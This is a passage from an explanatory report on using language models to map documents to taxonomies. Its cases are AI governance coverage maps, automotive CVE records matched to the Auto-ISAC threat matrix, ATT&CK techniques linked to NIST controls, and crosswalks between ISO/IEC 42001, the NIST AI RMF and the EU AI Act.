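|---|---|---|
| Responsible information sharing | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 3 |
| Security throughout the AI lifecycle | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 2, 3 |
| Inclusive access | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 4 |
| International coordination | 1, 2, 1 | 4, 5, 2 |
| Effective governance | 1, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
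| Average, all 15 categories | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Semitsu and colleagues describe the experts' agreement as high, which fits the 2023 order better than the 2025 plan. In the published scores, two experts differed by an average of 0.6 points on the order and 1.0 on the plan, or 0.8 over both. The models differed from the experts by 1 to 2 points on average, so the best models were not much further from an expert than the experts were from each other on the 2025 plan.

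Even the best model came little or no closer to these experts' scores than a program that gave every category a 2 or every category a 3. Always answering 2 would give an average difference of 1.1 points from the experts, and always answering 3 would give 1.2.

The models' scores could still be useful. A model that rated every category one point too high would also have an average difference of 1, but it would rank the categories exactly as the experts did, and subtracting a point would correct its scores. Semitsu and colleagues treat the gap largely as a calibration problem and attribute it to prompts that contained neither a detailed scoring guide nor worked examples. An average absolute difference can't distinguish a constant offset from scattered mistakes, but a rank correlation would, and the published data on two pairs would be enough for a first look.

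In another comparison, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of expert. For a given expert, the closest and most distant models differed in distance by 0.43 to 0.70 points, whereas switching experts changed a given model's distance by about 0.3. The 0.3 does not measure how well the experts agreed, because two experts can be equally far from a model's score when one scores higher and the other lower. Semitsu and colleagues conclude that their system is best used to draft summaries and point out possible differences for people to review. Three annotators and two pairs provide little support for a stronger conclusion, and newer models with a better prompt might well score closer to the experts.

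### What one similarity score can mean

The UK agenda appears to have more in common with the 2025 plan (average score 2.6) than with the 2023 order (1.8). All three experts also gave the plan a higher average. Yet the agenda is closer to the order on information sharing, and much of the plan's lead comes from a few categories such as inclusive access, where the order scores 0 and the plan scores 3 or 4. The ranking therefore depends on weighting all 15 categories equally. For a reader who cares mainly about incident reporting, the scores in that category are more useful than the average.

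A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because two documents receive it both when they have almost nothing in common on a subject and when one of them doesn't mention the subject. A government that wants to coordinate policy may need to negotiate in the first case but only add a paragraph in the second. The experts may have scored such cases differently from one another. On content authentication, the first expert gave both pairs a 0 and the third gave them a 2.

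High scores can also mislead because the models scored summaries of at most a few sentences, and short summaries tend to keep the subject while dropping deadlines, thresholds and exceptions. For example, a research agenda on the security of AI systems and a law that requires companies to secure them could both be summarized as "promotes security across the lifecycle". The pair would get a high score even though only the law creates a duty.

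Like cosine similarity, the score has no direction, so it can't show which of two documents is broader. The written comparison beside each score is more useful to a compliance team than the score itself, provided it cites passages in both documents that someone can check.

### A map of a thousand governance documents

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) reports the pilot of a larger project to identify which risks, sectors and actors AI laws and policies cover. The pilot is joint work by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains a taxonomy of 24 AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The pilot's documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards.

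The researchers first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. CSET reports that they then selected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's summary includes no figure for how well any model agreed with the reviewers. An update in April 2026 extended the map to more than 1,000 documents.

The coding scale changed between the two versions. According to a newsletter's account of the update by learnbydoingwithsteven (2026), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team replaced a five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one and revised the prompts to make the model less overconfident. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, give the levels for risks:

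- 1 (none): the document does not mention the risk.
- 2 (minimal): it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures against it.
- 3 (good): it sets out comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

Fewer levels make agreement easier because raters no longer have to choose between neighbouring scores such as 3 and 4. But the scores are less detailed, so a law with one paragraph of procedures on privacy and a law devoted entirely to privacy can both receive a 3.

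### The trouble with "governance failure"

In the pilot's preliminary findings, CSET listed governance failure (risk 6.5 in the taxonomy) first among the risks that the documents covered most. An older project page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, ranked it second, with a note that the ranking could not be used because the model's understanding of the category was "not correct enough".

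The misreading is easy to understand because the category covers governance that fails, such as an oversight body without the power to act, and a document that merely sets up an oversight body uses most of the same words. Under Hung and colleagues' scoring rules, a description of governance structures counts only if the document explicitly describes how those structures might fail or become ineffective. Nearly every text in an archive of laws and policies describes some governance structure, so a model that doesn't apply this condition could misscore almost every document.

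The warning is now weaker and less visible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current page on risk coverage still lists governance failure second, after security vulnerabilities, with no asterisk. Further down, the page has a general caveat that the classifications show some biases, "including over-attribution of coverage when governance-related language is present", but it doesn't name governance failure as the affected category. It also describes the scores as indicative of broad patterns. Governance failure's place near the top of the list is one such pattern, and the older note was a warning against using it.

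Other findings depend on the same labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* lists governance failure as one of five risks that documents address at every stage from design to operation. That page keeps the asterisk but omits the explanation. Hung and colleagues analysed 684 US federal documents from the map and also place governance among the risks that receive more attention.

The April revision may have reduced the problem but probably did not remove it, since learnbydoingwithsteven reports that the update's listed limitations still include over-attribution to governance failure, triggered by broad terms such as "risk management". It is also possible that many documents do discuss how oversight could fail. Reading a random sample of the documents that scored 2 or 3 in this category would show which explanation accounts for most of the ranking.

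### Random errors and a misread category

In a large collection, some errors matter less than others. The invented example below has 1,000 documents. In the third column, the model makes a random mistake on 10% of its decisions in every category. In the last column, it also misreads the governance failure category and marks half of the documents that do not cover it as covering it.

| Category | Documents that cover it | Expected count, random errors only | Expected count, governance failure misread |
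|---|---|---|---|
| System security | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Privacy | 400 | 420 | 420 |
| Governance failure | 150 | 220 | 560 |
| Multi-agent risks | 20 | 116 | 116 |

For system security, the random errors cancel because the model misses 50 documents and wrongly adds 50. In other categories they cancel only partly. For multi-agent risks, the model misses 2 of the 20 documents but wrongly adds 98 of the other 980, so the risk looks almost six times as common as it is. The categories still stay in the same order, and chance will typically change each count by only about ten documents, so an analyst could use the table to say which risks receive more attention.

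The misread category moves from third place to first. More data would make the wrong figure look more precise without correcting it. In a collection of 2,000 similar documents, the expected count would be 1,120, which is still 56%.

A model can misread governance failure with little effect on its overall accuracy. The 24 risks and 1,000 documents require 24,000 decisions, and misreading governance failure raises the total error rate only from 10% to about 11.4%. A six-document pilot is even less likely to expose the problem. Only six of its 144 decisions concern governance failure, so a model that got all six wrong could still agree with a reviewer on 96% of decisions.

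The effect also depends on what an analyst calculates from the labels. Hung and colleagues combine the 24 risks into one score per sector, which compares experts' ratings of the sector's vulnerability with the attention it receives. Governance failure is one of the 24 terms in that score, so an error in that category would distort the score much less than it distorts a ranking of risks. Their appendix repeats the comparison without AI welfare and rights, and repeating it without governance failure would test this directly.

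The choice of documents can also bias the results, even if every label is correct. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, AGORA leans towards recent US law and policy and leaves out generally applicable laws, such as securities regulation and civil rights law. Hung and colleagues find comparatively little coverage of finance and healthcare, and caution that general laws or sector rules may provide protections missing from their documents.

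### Validation since the pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study of the map is ongoing, and for now it uses spot checks to find misclassifications. Its closest published test with agreement figures comes from a sister project that classifies reports of AI incidents. In the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on a final set of labels. The team scored eight models against those labels.

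The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the incident's risk level under the EU AI Act. Several models matched or exceeded the human baseline on severity, but four of the eight scored below zero on risk level, which is worse than chance.

These errors were not strongly skewed, with 43% overstating the risk level and 57% understating it. The team asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy. This result is encouraging, but the team developed and tested the new wording on the same ten incidents, which favours the revised prompt. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to keep a separate set of incidents for later checks.

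The baseline also somewhat favors the models. The human figure compares one reviewer with another, while the models' figures compare each model with a consensus the reviewers reached through discussion. That consensus should contain fewer individual errors, so a model as good as a reviewer would tend to agree with it more often than the reviewers agreed with each other.

The test uses the same 24 risk categories as the governance map, and the leading models scored about one incident below the human baseline. But the test has only ten incidents, each assigned one category, so at least 14 categories had no example of their own. The result can't show whether a model recognizes those risks.

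A model can classify one category well and fail completely on another. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) uses a language model to find and classify mentions of AI in companies' annual reports, and compares the results with human labels for 474 passages. For the label "risk", precision was 0.82 and recall was 0.97. The model also labeled 40 passages as "harm", and all 40 labels were wrong because the sample contained no real examples of harm.

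Agreement also fell as the categories became finer. *The AI Risk Observatory* measures agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of labels that both the model and the human chose divided by the number that either chose. If the model picks "privacy" and "security" and the human picks only "privacy", the score is one half. The average was 0.73 for broad types of mention, such as risk or harm, and 0.33 for a taxonomy of ten risks. The study had no second independent annotator, so some of that gap may reflect passages on which people would also disagree.

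Human review of every label is the most thorough safeguard, and it is feasible at a moderate scale. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of the same 24 risks each of 200 large companies acknowledges in public documents. People then checked all 4,800 combinations of company and risk. The governance map has about five times as many decisions on risks alone.

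A team that can't check everything can still measure the errors in the categories that matter most to its conclusions. In the invented example, the model labels 560 documents as covering governance failure, but only 135 of them do. A reader who checked 50 of the 560 at random would expect to confirm about 12, or 24%, which gives an estimate of roughly 135 for the full set. A sample of 50 is too small to give the exact number, but it would show that governance failure does not belong at the top of the list.

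## Mapping car vulnerabilities to a catalogue of attack techniques

Security teams also use mappings to list the ways someone could attack a product. They start from CVE records, the short public descriptions of known software flaws, and link each flaw to a catalogue of attacker behaviour. The best-known catalogue is ATT&CK, from the US research organization MITRE. It groups behaviour into tactics (an attacker's goals) and techniques (methods of reaching them). For example, gaining a first foothold in a network is a tactic, and phishing is one technique for it.

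ATT&CK covers few attacks specific to cars, such as sending false messages over the internal network that connects the brakes, engine and other parts. Auto-ISAC (2024), the body through which carmakers share information about security threats, therefore released the *Automotive Threat Matrix*, a catalogue modelled on ATT&CK. The matrix lists tactics and techniques seen in validated attacks on vehicles and in reproducible research.

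### Why carmakers need the links

*UN Regulation No. 155* (R155; Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires carmakers to get a cybersecurity approval for each type of vehicle. In the EU, it has applied to new types of mass-produced cars since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

R155 requires a manufacturer to monitor for new vulnerabilities, keep its risk assessment current, and mitigate within a reasonable time any flaws that need a response. The manufacturer must report on this work at least once a year, and the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate if the reporting or the response falls short. The authority must also refuse approval if the manufacturer did not consider every threat on the regulation's list, which includes malicious diagnostic messages and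 flooding of the car's internal network.

Most manufacturers take their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard titled *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes the standard's threat analysis. Engineers identify what needs protecting, describe how someone could compromise it, and rate the harm. They then trace the attack paths, rate how feasible each is, combine harm and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide what to do about the risk.

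The Vehicle Certification Agency says the requirements of R155 "can be closely mapped" to ISO/SAE 21434, but does not specify the type of relation between them. UN guidance cited in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) more cautiously treats the standard as a good way to achieve at least partial compliance. One gap the paper identifies is that R155 requires a current risk assessment, while the standard is not explicit about how to update one.

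According to Grimm and colleagues, a new CVE record can affect the assessment in two ways. If the flaw fits a known attack path, the engineers may have to change the path's feasibility rating. If it fits none, they overlooked a threat. In either case, someone first has to work out what an attacker could do with the flaw. Auto-ISAC offers its matrix as an aid to reporting under R155, so manufacturers can choose whether to use it, but they have to interpret new flaws whichever catalogue they use.

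### Proposing the pairs

*When to Trust the Map* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of this interpretation a language model can do. Four automotive security experts labelled 269 CVE records about vehicles with 483 pairs of one tactic and one technique from the matrix, which has 14 tactics and 75 techniques. About half of the records have more than one correct pair.

The oldest 149 records served as worked examples for the model, and 62 newer ones were used to tune the system. The remaining 58, all published in 2024 or 2025, formed the test set, which had 98 correct pairs. Records with nearly identical descriptions stayed in the same group so that the model could not copy an answer from a near-duplicate.

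The method proposes pairs in stages.

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reads the flaw's description, the definitions of the tactics and some worked examples, and selects the tactics that apply. It can answer only with one of the 14 valid identifiers. The program repeats this five times.
2. For each tactic selected, the model chooses among the techniques that belong to it. The prompt contains the eight most similar examples with that tactic. The program repeats this five times too.
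3. The program keeps every pair that appeared at least once.

The table compares the result with those of simpler methods on the test set. The numbers of proposals for the simpler methods are calculated from the published averages per flaw.

| Method | Proposed | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying labels from the most similar older flaws | 122 | 30 | 0.246 | 0.306 | 0.273 |
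| Classifier based on word counts | 149 | 45 | 0.302 | 0.459 | 0.364 |
| GPT-5.2, single prompt | 264 | 73 | 0.277 | 0.745 | 0.403 |
| GPT-5.2, staged method | 185 | 73 | 0.395 | 0.745 | 0.516 |

The staged method found no more correct pairs than the single prompt, but it reduced the number of wrong pairs from 191 to 112. Heo and colleagues attribute the reduction to the two stages and the worked examples. The single prompt had neither and wasn't repeated, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered most.

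Both versions of GPT-5.2 were better at identifying the attacker's goal (the tactic) than the technique used to achieve it. On tactics alone, the staged method had a precision of 0.529 and a recall of 0.883.

These scores may slightly understate precision. The experts labelled only directly verifiable stages of an attack and left out secondary effects, so a proposed later stage counts as wrong even if it is plausible. But the test is easier than practice, because the researchers removed flaws that the experts could not agree on or that did not fit the matrix. A carmaker's system would have to handle those flaws too.

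### Estimating which pairs to trust

Because six in every ten proposals were wrong, nobody could load the 185 pairs directly into a risk assessment. The study's main contribution is a confidence estimate that separates the pairs likely to be right from the rest. In *ReCon*, the models' own confidence scores added little information beyond the verdict. In this study, a small statistical model calculates the estimate from two kinds of signal.

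The simpler signal is how often the model repeats a choice across runs. If it selected a tactic in four of five runs, and then a technique under that tactic in three of five, the pair's consistency is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48.

The other signal comes from a separate call to GPT-5.2 that checks the evidence. The model first extracts six facts from the flaw's description, such as the affected component, the interface an attacker would use and the effect on the vehicle. If the description doesn't specify one of these, the model marks it as unknown. It then gives each proposed pair three scores from 0 to 1, for how far the facts support it, how far they contradict it, and whether they are sufficient to judge it. The prompt leaves out how often each pair came up in the earlier runs.

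A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, combines these four numbers with two products (consistency × support and consistency × sufficiency). The products let the estimate rise most when a pair is both stable and well supported. Heo and colleagues fitted the weights on the 62 tuning records, then calibrated the output so that, for example, about 80% of the pairs with an estimate of 0.8 should be correct. On the test set, the estimates differed from the actual share of correct pairs by about 6 percentage points on average.

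They use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the estimate separates correct pairs from wrong ones. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct pair has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random estimates give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Signals used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Repetition and evidence check | 0.868 |
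| Evidence check only | 0.851 |
| Repetition only | 0.705 |

Pairing each of the 73 correct proposals with each of the 112 wrong ones gives 8,176 comparisons. Repetition alone gets the equivalent of about 2,400 the wrong way round, while the full system gets about 1,100 wrong. Adding repetition to the evidence check barely improves the result.

Repetition is weak evidence that an answer is correct because, as in Voicu's study, a model that misreads a description tends to misread it again. Repeated runs may still be worthwhile at the proposal stage, since a correct pair needs to appear in only one of five runs to stay on the list.

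GPT-5.2 both proposes the pairs and checks them, so some of the same misunderstandings could affect both steps. The high AUROC shows that the check still catches many of the model's errors. Heo and colleagues say the test needs repeating with a checker from a different model family.

### Accept, review or hold

The system routes each pair according to its estimate. It automatically accepts pairs above an upper threshold, sends pairs in the middle to an analyst, and holds pairs below 0.10 until more evidence is available. An operator can move the upper threshold without retraining anything. The researchers chose three settings on the tuning records and applied them unchanged to the test set.

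| Mode (upper threshold) | Accepted | Correct among accepted | Sent to review | Correct among reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High coverage (0.21) | 125 | 67 (54%) | 53 | 6 (11%) |
| Balanced (0.38) | 83 | 60 (72%) | 95 | 13 (14%) |
| Strict (0.74) | 49 | 43 (88%) | 129 | 30 (23%) |

In every mode the system held the same seven pairs, and all seven were wrong.

The strict mode more than doubles the precision of the unsorted list. Heo and colleagues intend it for workflows in which accepted pairs enter a manufacturer's vulnerability register without further review. Six errors in 49 is a lot for that purpose, and the 95% interval for precision runs from 78% to 96%, so the error rate could be more than one in five. A manufacturer using the strict mode this way would at least need to check a random sample of the accepted pairs periodically.

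The strict threshold is also uncertain, ranging from 0.43 to 0.94 when the researchers resampled the tuning records. Precision on the test set stayed between 0.78 and 0.90 over that range, so the choice of threshold affects the analysts' workload more than the quality of what the system accepts.

Analysts still have a lot to review. In strict mode, they receive 70% of the proposals, and more than three quarters of those are wrong. They can also use the estimate to review the highest-ranked pairs first (the AUROC within the review group is 0.74). No analysts took part in the experiment, so it doesn't measure how much time the system saves or how often a person would approve a bad pair.

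### The pairs that never reach a reviewer

All three routes begin with the 185 proposals, which include only 73 of the 98 correct pairs, so the other 25 are never reviewed. LogMap's checks of uncertain pairs are likewise limited to pairs that an earlier stage has proposed.

The next table shows calculated results for strict mode with different kinds of review. The fallible analyst rejects one in ten correct pairs and approves one in ten incorrect ones.

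| Review | Correct pairs in final list | Wrong pairs in final list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, accepted pairs only | 43 | 6 | 88% | 44% |
| Fallible analyst checks the 129 | 70 | about 16 | 81% | 71% |
| Perfect analyst checks the 129 | 73 | 6 | 92% | 74% |
| Perfect analyst checks all 185 | 73 | 0 | 100% | 74% |

Even if an analyst checks every proposed pair without error, the final list is missing a quarter of the correct pairs. An auditor reading it later would find no errors and see a list that looked complete.

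In a risk assessment, missing pairs can be more dangerous than wrong ones. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, the standard gives the example of using the highest feasibility rating when several attack paths lead to the same threat. Under that rule, a path added by mistake can't lower the rating, but an overlooked path can leave it too low. Suppose the engineers know of a difficult attack through the diagnostic port and rate it "low". If the mapping omits an easy attack over Bluetooth that would rate "high", the threat keeps its "low" rating and may get no protection.

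To find omissions, an analyst has to start from the flaws instead of the proposals, as in the recall check described earlier. Another option is to merge the lists from two methods. The single prompt and the staged method each found 73 of the 98 correct pairs. If these are not the same 73, a combined list would contain more of the 98, but the analyst would also have more wrong proposals to review. The published results give only totals, so the possible gain is unknown.

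The omissions also follow a pattern. In 14 of the 25 cases, the model found the right tactic but not the right technique, mostly when the goal was to run code on the vehicle or to gain initial access. In eight cases it missed a supporting tactic, such as evading detection or communicating with a system after taking it over. An analyst could check every flaw for techniques that serve these goals, whatever the model proposed.

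### Defects and intent

Heo and colleagues say both patterns arise because a CVE record describes a defect, while the matrix describes what an attacker is trying to do. An invented record might read: *A buffer overflow in the Bluetooth component of the entertainment system allows a nearby attacker to execute code.* This identifies the broken part and the immediate result, but not whether an attacker would use the flaw to get into the car, move on to another component, or hide an earlier intrusion. An expert adds these goals from knowledge of how attacks on cars unfold.

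Some of the 25 missing pairs may depend on facts the model didn't have. It had only the CVE description of each flaw, whereas the experts could consult vendors' advisories and published research. Giving the model the same documents would show how many pairs it missed for this reason, and is an obvious improvement for a manufacturer to try. GPT-5.2 is also no longer current, and a newer model may infer more from the CVE description alone.

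The problem of intent also appears in text that describes real attacks. *SoK* (Büchel, Paladini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 works on extracting ATT&CK techniques from threat reports, in which security companies and agencies describe what attackers did. One technique in ATT&CK is modifying the Windows registry, a database of system settings. Another is adding an entry to the registry so that a malicious program starts whenever the user logs on. Both change the registry and differ only in purpose. Büchel and colleagues point out that even a human expert may be unable to tell which technique a single sentence describes.

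Published results in this field were hard to compare because each team used its own data and often its own version of the ATT&CK catalogue. Büchel and colleagues therefore rebuilt the main components and tested them under the same conditions. Language models and trained classifiers did best when the possible techniques were known in advance. When any ATT&CK technique could appear, as in practice, an older approach that searches for words using handwritten rules beat both. The researchers also found a performance limit that no existing approach could overcome, and attributed much of it to ambiguous definitions and a lack of good labelled data. They concluded that these methods were "not yet reliable enough" for fully automatic use.

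That verdict is from August 2025. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026), a later replication, used the same 29 methods and a small, old language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The ranking of rules above language models may well not hold for current systems. However, a better model cannot resolve an ambiguity in the catalogue unless the text supplies the missing context.

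The replication covered 90 reports on three major attacks (SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils). Combining the techniques found in all reports on the same attack raised the median F1 of the language-model methods from 0.48 on single reports to 0.60. Up to a third of the best method's wrong proposals still closely resembled a correct technique. For example, it confused developing an attack tool with obtaining one.

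### From techniques to controls

Linking a list of attack techniques to protective measures makes it useful for compliance. *SMSI*, a course project at the University of Ottawa, automates this step. It starts from a system diagram, looks up known flaws in each component, maps them to ATT&CK techniques, and recommends controls from NIST's SP 800-53.

An expert crosswalk from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense links 470 ATT&CK techniques to SP 800-53 controls and provides a reference for the last step. *SMSI* used it to score embedding models and a word-count method on 94 techniques. Each method ranked the controls by similarity to each technique. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1 ÷ the rank of the first correct control. A correct control in second place counts as 0.5, and one in tenth place as 0.1. The table also includes results for mapping 45 flaws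 to techniques.

| Method | Flaw to technique (MRR) | Technique to control (MRR) |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.082 | 0.179 |
| MiniLM, a general embedding model | 0.252 | 0.124 |
| SecureBERT, trained on security texts | 0.033 | 0.582 |

SecureBERT was the best model at one task and the worst at the other. *SMSI* plausibly attributes this to vocabulary, since the descriptions of techniques and controls share formal security terms, while CVE records are full of product jargon. A good score on one mapping task is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another, even within the same process.

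SecureBERT ranked a correct control first for 45% of the techniques and placed at least one in the top ten for 80%. Most techniques need several controls, so finding one doesn't show that the list is complete. The finished tool relies mainly on the experts' crosswalk. Its score gives a weight of 0.72 to whether a pair is in the crosswalk and 0.28 to similarity of wording, so a pair the experts listed always outranks one they didn't. Similarity matters most for techniques the crosswalk doesn't cover.

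*SMSI* tested a language model only on linking flaws to techniques. Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, could name up to five techniques for each of 419 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. At least one answer was correct for 78% of the flaws. But the model found only 35% of all the correct techniques, even though the reference lists an average of about two per flaw. A tool can therefore score well on the first measure while missing most of the correct links.

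Missing a technique removes a control from the list only if no other identified technique requires that control, so the share of controls missed can differ from the share of techniques missed. Haque and colleagues report that missing about 10% of techniques left about 23% of the necessary controls uncovered, but their detailed results make such a large jump doubtful. The 23% comes from the SolarWinds attack, for which the language models' recall levelled off at 0.75, so they missed about a quarter of the techniques.

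More worryingly, all 29 methods, from handwritten rules to language models, missed some of the same controls in all three attacks, including controls on intrusion monitoring and managing suppliers. Comparing the methods' outputs would not have revealed those gaps, because there was no disagreement about them.

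## ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI framework and the EU AI Act: similar wording, different duties

Carmakers have to relate a regulation, R155, to a voluntary standard. Companies that build or use AI similarly have to relate the European Union's AI Act to two voluntary frameworks, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). All three call for risk management, documentation, human oversight and attention to data, often in similar words. But they place these duties on different parties and apply them to different things, so a mapping can pair two requirements that look equivalent but aren't.

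### What each framework binds

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organization's management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records it uses to run its AI work. Annex A of the standard adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026). An accredited body can certify the organization, typically for three years with annual audits. The certificate covers how the organization works and does not approve any particular AI system.

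The AI RMF is voluntary guidance with four functions. Organizations set policies and responsibilities under Govern, establish the context and identify risks under Map, analyse and track those risks under Measure, and decide what to do about them under Manage. NIST offers no certification, so organizations declare their own alignment.

The AI Act is a law that regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose and gives duties to people and companies according to their role. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. Most of the detailed duties concern high-risk systems, which are either safety components of regulated products (Annex I) or systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring.

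| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Organizations that adopt it | Nobody | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors |
| What it governs | The management system | The handling of AI risk over a system's life | Each AI system, by intended purpose |
| Who decides that a risk is high | The organization | The organization | The legislature, through lists |
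| Usual evidence | Certificate, audit records | The organization's own records | Technical documentation, conformity assessment |

### The AI Act's timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the stages for high-risk systems, partly because the supporting standards were late. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

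| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, except those on high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI output by generative systems that were on the market before August |
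| 2 December 2027 | Rules on high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules on high-risk systems in products under Annex I |

Articles 9 and 10, used in the two examples below, are among the postponed rules and do not yet apply. Even once they apply, a provider generally won't have to meet them to keep selling a type and model that was already on the market, unless it significantly changes the design. A company therefore can't tell from a crosswalk that lists only "Article 10" whether the duty applies to its system, or when.

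### Data governance: Article 10 and Annex A

Many crosswalks pair Article 10 of the Act, on data and data governance, with the data controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, which cover the same subject but set different duties.

| | Article 10 | Data controls in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The provider of a high-risk system | Any organization that has adopted the standard |
| What they must do | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose; detect, prevent and correct harmful bias | Define and document how the organization acquires, prepares and traces data; set its own requirements for data quality and meet them |
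| For which object | The training, validation and testing data of one system | Data for all AI systems within the management system's scope |
| With what evidence | Technical documentation for that system | Documented processes and criteria, which an auditor samples |

The most important difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organization decide what counts as good data, whereas Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets criteria itself. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its data rule allows no more than 1% of fields to be empty and requires a recorded source for every CV. An auditor confirms that the company follows its rule, although a careful auditor might object that the rule demands too little. But nearly all the CVs came from men under 40, so the data don't represent the people whom the software will rank. The company therefore doesn't meet Article 10, which requires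 representative data.

Conversely, the company could assemble excellent data for the ranking software and still fail the ISO controls because it has no process for the data behind its customer chatbot. The chatbot is within the scope of the company's management system, but Article 10 doesn't cover it because it isn't a high-risk system.

The correct relation is therefore overlap. For a single high-risk system, the ISO controls are nearly a subset of Article 10, because Article 10 also covers where data come from and how the provider prepares them. Either label is defensible if the row states its scope.

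To find out whether software treats ethnic groups differently, a company may also need data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law specially protects. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the AI Act, allows providers to process such data in exceptional cases. Six conditions apply, including that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough and that the provider deletes the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The permission also covers deployers and other AI systems, but Article 4a does not require bias checks in those cases. ISO/IEC 42001 can call for a company to examine its data but cannot give it permission to process sensitive data. A mapping that marks the two bias checks as equivalent would hide the legal conditions on how the company may carry them out.

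### Risk management: Article 9, clause 6.1, Map and Measure

All three frameworks have requirements on risk management. Dhiman puts Article 9 of the EU AI Act, clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's Map and Measure functions in one row of a table, without stating the type of relation between them.

| | Article 9 | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1 | NIST Map and Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The provider of a high-risk system | An organization that has adopted the standard | Nobody; organizations may choose to |
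| What they do | Identify and evaluate risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse; reduce them until what remains is acceptable; test the system | Plan for risks to the management system; assess and treat AI risks by the organization's own criteria; assess effects on people and society | Describe the context, identify risks, then measure and track them |
| For which object | One system | AI work within the management system's scope | An AI system in its context of use |
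| Risks to what | Health, safety and fundamental rights | The organization's objectives, and also people and society | People, organizations and the environment |
| With what evidence | Records of the risk process and tests, in the system's documentation | Risk and impact assessments, treatment plan, audit findings | The organization's own records and measurements |
| Relation to Article 9 | – | Overlap | Overlap |

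Map and Measure cover identifying and assessing risks, but not reducing them. A lender could follow both, find that its credit-scoring software wrongly rejects many applicants from one region, record the finding and leave the software unchanged. Article 9 requires the provider to address the problem. Adding the Manage function to the row would close much of this gap, but NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable.

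Clause 6.1 does include treatment, so its difference from Article 9 is harder to see. Suppose the lender built the software itself and lists "lawsuits from rejected applicants" as a risk. It buys insurance and records the risk as treated. The insurance protects the lender, but applicants from that region still don't get loans. A good impact assessment under the same clause would record this harm, but the lender would still decide by its own criteria whether to tolerate it. Article 9 requires measures that protect the applicants.

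Privacy law has a similar problem. *From Regulation to Implementation* (Bücheler, Watson and Richards, 2026) cites a warning that companies are used to assessing risks to themselves, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to assess risks to individuals. Both are risk assessments, so a mapper who compares only their topic would pair them.

### Whether such rows can ever be equal

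Dhiman argues that crosswalks flatten three differences that no change of vocabulary can remove.

- **Legal status.** A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an organization runs a conforming management system. It does not establish that a given AI system meets the law. Dhiman calls treating it as proof of legal compliance "a category error with liability consequences".
- **Governed object.** A control that works at the level of the organization does not automatically fulfil a duty about one system. The same activity may need both an organizational process and a record for each system.
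- **Concept of risk.** The Act assigns a system to a category in advance, by its intended purpose. NIST treats risk as something to measure in context. A system can be high-risk in law although measurements find little remaining risk, so Dhiman advises companies to record both verdicts instead of averaging them.

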